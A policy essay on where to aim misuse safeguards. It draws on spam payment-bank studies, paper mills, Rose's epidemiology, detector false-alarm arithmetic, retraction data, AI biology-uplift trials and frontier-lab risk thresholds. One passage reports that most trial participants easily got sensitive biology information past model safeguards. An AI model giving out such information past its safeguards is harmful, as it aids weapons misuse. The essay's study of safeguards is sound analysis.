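A service isn't a good target just because many sellers use it. One company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names, but a seller who lost a domain name could easily buy another. Levchenko and colleagues therefore compared how hard each service was to replace, including the sales a business would lose while it looked for a new supplier. Their comparison uses 2011 prices.

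| Service | Alternatives | What replacing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Often less than $1 |
| Web hosting | Thousands of hosts and millions of hijacked computers | From about $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | The few banks willing to take risky business | Setup fees and a delay of days or weeks |

The team suggested that American card-issuing banks could refuse card payments to the banks that served spammers. A few test purchases would keep the list of those banks current, and the issuers could update it faster than a seller could open a new account.

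Card networks and the owners of copied brands soon tried something similar, closing individual sellers' accounts after complaints. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues measured the results by buying from 40 of the sales networks over two years. Whenever an account fell out of use, they tracked their next purchase from the same network.

| Next purchase after an account went out of use | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint |
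|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Went through a different bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |
| Number of accounts | 44 | 16 | 141 | 32 |

After a complaint, most sellers of medicines found another bank, and they were no more likely to stop selling than sellers whose accounts had closed without a complaint. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop. With only 16 accounts, that difference could be chance, but other evidence supports it. One network told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software networks had closed.

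McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign succeeded because it covered every network and attacked each new account as it appeared, so banks had no reason to take the business. The complaints about medicines were less thorough, and the medicine trade was larger and more profitable. Changing banks was still expensive for sellers. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

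Closing these accounts cut off income for the organisers and for many of the people who sent the spam, who worked on commission and relied on the network for the shop, the goods and the payments. Action against a shared service can therefore stop low-skill offenders without finding them. It has no effect on careless people, who don't need the service.

For paper mills, the closest equivalents to the card networks are Scopus and Web of Science. But a journal on their lists is easy to replace, more like a domain name than a bank account, which is how ARDA kept expanding through journal hopping. Mills can also replace journals faster than the indexes drop them. Levchenko and colleagues expected to block banks faster than sellers could replace them, whereas Web of Science dropped the journal *Bioengineered* about four years after its publisher began investigating. Dropping all of a mill's known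 journals together, and sooner, would come closer to the software campaign.

Developers are unlikely to stop attackers from using cheap open models, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does next. Illegal resellers are easier to disrupt because they depend on access that a developer can withdraw.

### Do simple checks only teach offenders to hide?

Some people object that a simple check removes the clumsy offenders and helps the rest learn to evade it. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that finding tools is less of a problem than testing and installing them, because they have a "short useful lifetime" as AI improves and users react. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research integrity director, also expects paper mills to keep evolving.

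Businesses adapt. ARDA replaced its journals, and the sellers of medicines replaced their banks. In a later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described how payment processors for counterfeiters had built defences against investigators. A business can spread the cost of adapting over thousands of sales, and it soon notices when something stops working.

Careless authors who don't read their own reference lists are unlikely to study how a journal checks them. Fabricated references were still becoming more common in early 2026, after years of publicity about chatbots inventing them. When careless authors do respond to a check, the easiest response is often to correct the mistake, as intended.

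Adapting can also be expensive for businesses. After the complaints, some sellers of medicines began vetting new customers so strictly that they drove many away. One advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. A safeguard that offenders learn to avoid may still reduce harm if avoiding it takes them time or loses them sales.

The objection is more convincing when a check looks for a by-product of bad work rather than the fault itself. A nonexistent reference is a fault, and replacing it with a real one that supports the claim improves the paper. A tortured phrase is mainly a clue that the paper is bad, so if a paper mill learns to remove it, the paper is just as worthless and readers are less likely to notice.

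Suppose a journal receives 1,000 careless papers and 100 from paper mills. Without a check at submission, volunteers later find 30 of the mill papers because they share a clue. The journal then introduces a check that stops 800 of the careless papers. The mills learn to remove the clue, so the check stops only 10 of their papers and the volunteers find none of the rest. The check has stopped 800 careless papers but let 20 more mill papers escape detection. It would do more harm than good only if a mill paper were more than 40 times as damaging as a careless one (800 ÷ 20).

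These numbers are invented, and a fabricated clinical trial could well exceed that ratio. But the loss depends on the volunteers having no other evidence. Paper mills have to get their papers published somewhere, and the links between their authors, editors and submissions are harder to remove than a strange phrase. Publishers that also check for those links lose less from a simple check.

Careless users can also become harder to detect without trying to. If ordinary chatbots start verifying references, as academic search tools already do, fabricated references should become rare. Some authors will still paste in text they haven't read, but editors will have lost one of the easiest ways to notice.

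Low-skill offenders often can't work out how to get past a safeguard, so many stop when a model refuses or a journal rejects their paper. Others pay somebody who has already found a way, as a paper mill's customers do. A simple check therefore stops them only while that help is hard to find or too expensive.

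## Should safeguards be aimed at the many or the few?

Doctors faced a similar choice long before AI. A health service can find and treat the people most likely to get a disease, or it can try to lower everyone's risk a little. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) argued that doctors naturally prefer to treat people at high risk, but that this often prevents less disease than a small reduction in risk across the whole population.

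One of Rose's examples is Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 or over had about 20 times the risk of mothers under 30, but because they had only 1% of all babies, they had only 13% of the babies with the condition. Mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies and 51% of those with the condition. Many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that works only on capable offenders could miss most misuse.

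Rose also doubted that doctors could identify the right people. A British heart study picked out the 2% of men who had both the usual risk factors and early signs of heart disease. Over five years, 22% of them had a heart attack, compared with 4% of all the men. But most of the high-risk men did not have one, and 88% of the heart attacks happened to men outside that group.

### When a few offenders outweigh the rest

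Rose's argument fails if risk is concentrated enough in a small group. Mothers under 30 outnumbered mothers over 40 by 78 to one, so the older group would have had more affected babies if its risk had been more than 78 times that of the younger group. Misuse can easily be more concentrated than that, because one offender can cause harm hundreds of times and some offences do far more harm than others.

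Suppose there are 9,900 careless offenders who each cause one unit of harm and 100 capable offenders who each cause *s* units. An organisation can afford either an automatic check (A) or a team of investigators (B).

| Safeguard | Careless offenders stopped | Capable offenders stopped | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 5,940 + 5*s* |
| B | 5% | 40% | 495 + 40*s* |

The two options avert equal harm when 5,940 + 5*s* = 495 + 40*s*, which gives *s* = 5,445 ÷ 35, or about 156. The investigators are the better choice only if a capable offender does more than about 156 times as much harm as a careless one.

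Capable offenders cause half of the harm when *s* is 99 and 55% when *s* is 120. Even at 120, the automatic check averts more harm than the investigators do (6,540 units against 5,295), because it stops 60% of the careless offenders, while the investigators stop only 40% of the capable ones. Knowing which group does more damage therefore isn't enough to choose a safeguard.

The break-even point moves a long way if the investigators do better or worse than expected:

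| Capable offenders stopped by B | B is better once *s* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 363 |
| 40% | 156 |
| 60% | 99 |

Organisations seldom know this percentage, since they can't count the capable offenders they missed. The model also assumes that the two safeguards cost the same. If the investigators cost twice as much, they would have to prevent twice as much harm to be as good value, and the break-even point would rise to about 380.

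The comparison can also use each group's total harm, which avoids counting offenders. With the original percentages, the investigators are better if the capable group's total is more than 1.57 times the careless group's (55 ÷ 35). In HMRC's figures, all deliberate tax crime costs about three quarters as much as carelessness, so the automatic check would be better there. But those figures cover only the losses left after existing enforcement, so they are more useful for deciding what to add than what to cut.

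Rose thought the two approaches were "not usually in competition", and the model mostly supports that. If the safeguards work independently, using both stops 62% of careless offenders and 43% of capable ones. When *s* is 200, the investigators alone avert 8,495 units, and adding the automatic check averts another 6,243. An organisation that can pay for both should usually have both, unless one of them harms too many innocent people.

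### The cost of false alarms

A measure that covers a whole population offers each person only a small benefit, so even a small risk can outweigh it. Rose's example was a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though it caused fatal complications in only about one person in 1,000 each year. Safeguards against misuse can have the same problem, because nearly everyone they screen is innocent.

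Suppose an AI company has a million users, 100 of whom are capable offenders. Its detector catches 99% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- offenders flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- other users flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- share of flags that are correct: 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Suppose 100 of a million users are offenders. A detector that catches 99% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,100 people, only 99 of them offenders. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

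The same detector would do much better against a common offence. If 10,000 of the million users were offenders, it would flag 9,900 of them and 9,900 innocent users, so half its flags would be correct. Automatic detection therefore suits widespread carelessness better than rare, capable misuse, even when it detects both equally well.

A second check can make up for much of this. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both checks would flag about 98 offenders and 100 innocent users. But independence is hard to achieve. Two detectors that both react to unusual wording, for example, will tend to make the same mistakes.

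The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what happens to the person flagged. Suppose the investigators in the earlier model rely on the first detector and wrongly flag about 10,000 people. If one unit of harm is an hour of somebody's time and each of these people loses half an hour proving their innocence, the total harm is 5,000 units, and the break-even point rises from 156 to about 298. If the company instead suspends everyone flagged and each innocent person loses a 40-hour working week, the break-even point rises to about 11,600.

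Weak evidence can justify asking a question but not imposing a penalty. If a journal wrongly queries a reference, the author can send a link to the article in a few minutes. A company that closes an account on equally weak evidence may interrupt someone's work for weeks.

### Who gets wrongly flagged?

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a fifth of authors write in a second language, and a detector wrongly flags 3% of them but only 0.5% of other authors. The overall rate is 1% (0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5%), but authors writing in a second language receive 60% of the false alarms.

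These percentages are invented, but the risk is real whenever a detector relies on style. Scancar's screening of cancer research relied on style and was trained on few genuine Chinese papers. Tortured phrases and nonexistent references are fairer evidence, because weak English seldom produces either.

Given the pattern Yin's team found, a publisher could catch more fabricated references by checking inexperienced authors more closely, but these authors may also find it harder to recover from a false accusation. A doctoral student may not have an established professor's long record or know the editor, and could miss a job or grant deadline while waiting for an appeal.

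An author accused of inventing a reference can produce the article, but it is much harder for an author to prove that they wrote a paragraph that resembles a chatbot's. Publishers can therefore reduce the burden on both groups by checking every manuscript for faults that an author can disprove or correct, and leaving judgements about style to people.

### Should journals watch some countries more closely?

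One case for aiming safeguards at the few comes from the geography of retractions. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 107 million works published from 1992 to 2021, including about 31,000 that journals had retracted. They calculated the share of each year's works that were retracted, so that growth in publishing would not look like growth in misconduct. This share doubled about every 5.6 years and reached 0.12% for works published in 2021.

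Between 1992 and 2021, publishing spread to more countries while retractions became more concentrated. The number of countries that produced 90% of publications rose from about 25 to nearly 40, while the number that accounted for 90% of retractions fell from roughly 15 to fewer than ten. Venturini and colleagues conclude that uniform global policies would miss the worst-affected places, and call for focused monitoring of high-risk countries, publishers and fields.

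The contrast looks smaller on another of their measures, the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every country has an equal share and approaches one when a single country has everything. Between 1992 and 2021 it fell from 0.92 to 0.88 for publications and rose from 0.55 to 0.90 for retractions, so the two figures ended nearly the same. The starting figure for retractions is less reliable because retractions were rare in 1992.

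China and India had retraction rates about 4.5 times the world average of 0.12%, while the United States had about a fifth of the average. Even the higher rate is only 0.54%, or one paper in 185. If journals had retracted only a quarter of the papers that deserved it, nearly 98% of papers from the two countries would still be sound. So an author's country is a poor guide to whether a particular paper is bad, much as Rose's risk factors were a poor guide to which man would have a heart attack.

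The fairness objection is that retraction rates depend partly on how closely journals check papers. Venturini and colleagues accept that they can't separate differences in misconduct from differences in detection, and that English-language journals may scrutinise papers by non-native speakers more intensely. If 2% of papers are bad in each of two countries, but journals catch 10% of them in one and 40% in the other, the retraction rates will be 0.2% and 0.8%. If journals then watch the second country more closely, the gap will widen and seem to justify the extra scrutiny.

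Venturini and colleagues point out that weak screening or language barriers could also hide bad papers in countries with low rates. Because the journal *Anaesthesia* routinely requested spreadsheets from only seven countries, it couldn't tell whether false data were rarer elsewhere. Requesting data from everyone, or from a random sample, would be fairer and would let the journal find out.

Publishers are a better target for close monitoring than countries. Two or three publishers accounted for half of the retractions of papers published in 2021. A publisher chooses its editors and checks and can change them when its record is poor, while an author can't control other researchers in the same country. National figures may still help governments, which set some of the promotion rules that reward authors for publishing more.

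### When one success could be a catastrophe

The best argument for concentrating on a few offenders is that the worst harms have no obvious upper limit. Suppose one capable offender has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster of 100 million units of harm. The expected harm is 10,000 units, slightly more than all 9,900 careless offenders cause in the model. It would then be reasonable to accept 10,000 false alarms, each wasting half an hour, to reliably stop that person.

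The weakness of this argument is that it depends on a probability nobody can measure. If the chance is really one in 10 million, the expected harm falls to ten units, and the burden of the same safeguard far outweighs the harm it prevents. An organisation could justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster, so evidence about what AI actually lets people do is especially valuable.

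Biological weapons are the usual example. Few people have both the skill and the wish to make one, and the main worry about AI is that it could supply the skill. Randomised trials have begun to test whether it can, using participants with little biology experience.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks between June and August 2025. In the trial, 77 novices had access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 others had the internet alone. All worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that modelled a sequence relevant to biological misuse. The developers' safety filters were off, so their refusals can't explain the result.

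Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even made success less likely. The AI group tended to get further through the tasks before stopping.

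Novices gained much more from AI when they worked entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

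The results may differ because laboratory work takes practical skill, which people can't easily learn from text. But the models in the laboratory trial also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They conclude that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. The 2025 result is therefore weak reassurance about the models available at the end of 2026.

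Greater laboratory skill would raise the danger by a smaller proportion than the gain in skill. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that a future finding of fivefold uplift would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they expected other obstacles to remain, including the need to find someone who wants to cause an outbreak.

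### Thresholds based on skill

These trials measure help for beginners, but experts with AI could be more dangerous. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and comes first, and that future studies should use realistic attackers. An expert can recognise a model's mistakes and may need help with only one difficult step.

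Rose makes the argument for worrying about beginners. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass killing if they could. There would be about 50 such people among 50 million with a basic technical education, but probably none among a few hundred leading specialists. A small increase in each beginner's chance of success could therefore matter a great deal, unless that chance is still practically zero.

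The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate thresholds for the two cases. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace scarce, world-leading expertise for a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes.

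Anthropic recommends a different standard of protection for each threshold. For the lower one, developers should show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For the higher one, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. These standards are meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them alone. For the higher threshold, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

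OpenAI also defines a threshold by the user's skill. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at that level before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

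OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The biological thresholds could also change.

Both companies define these thresholds by who could benefit from a model, but filtering is based mostly on what a user asks. As in cybersecurity, honest users and attackers may ask the same question, so false alarms mostly affect legitimate biologists. Anthropic's policy reduces this problem by allowing exemptions for trusted users.

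### Reaching customers through their suppliers

Some offenders, such as paper mills' customers and criminals who rent ransomware, can cause harm only because others supply them. A safeguard aimed at one group may therefore also stop the other.

This dependence changes the earlier model. Suppose half of the 9,900 minor offenders are careless and the other half are low-skill criminals who rent tools from the 100 capable offenders. Each minor offender still causes one unit of harm, and *s* covers only the harm the suppliers do themselves. The automatic check stops 60% of both minor groups, as before. The investigators stop 40% of the suppliers, which leaves 40% of the customers without tools.

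If all those customers give up, the investigators become the better choice once *s* exceeds about 106 instead of 156. If half of them find another supplier, the threshold is about 134. The advantage depends on how quickly customers can replace what they lose, as it did with spammers' bank accounts.

Action against customers can also hurt suppliers. If universities stopped promoting people for the number of papers they publish, mills would have fewer buyers, and careless authors would have less reason to rush out papers they hadn't checked. This is closer to Rose's population strategy than screening every manuscript would be, because it tries to remove a cause that makes the problem common. But committees would have to read candidates' work, and judgements of quality can be biased in ways that a count of papers is not.

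Venturini and colleagues also want reforms to cover incentives as well as editorial practice. They found that the share of authors with a retracted paper doubled every 5.7 years, almost as fast as the share of papers retracted. They consider this consistent with risk spreading from researcher to researcher, for example through outsourced authorship or habits picked up from collaborators. But it is weak evidence of such spread, because the two shares would also rise together if the number of authors on each retracted paper stayed about the same.

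Action against suppliers doesn't reach careless people, and it may become less useful against low-skill offenders. Someone who once had to rent an attack tool or buy a manuscript may now be able to produce one with a model, in which case shutting down the supplier would no longer stop them.

Careless, malicious and skilled users of an AI service all share the same supplier, the developer. When X restricted Grok's image editing, the restriction applied to all of them, and X didn't have to work out which was which. But a developer can restrict only people who use its own service, not attackers who run open models.
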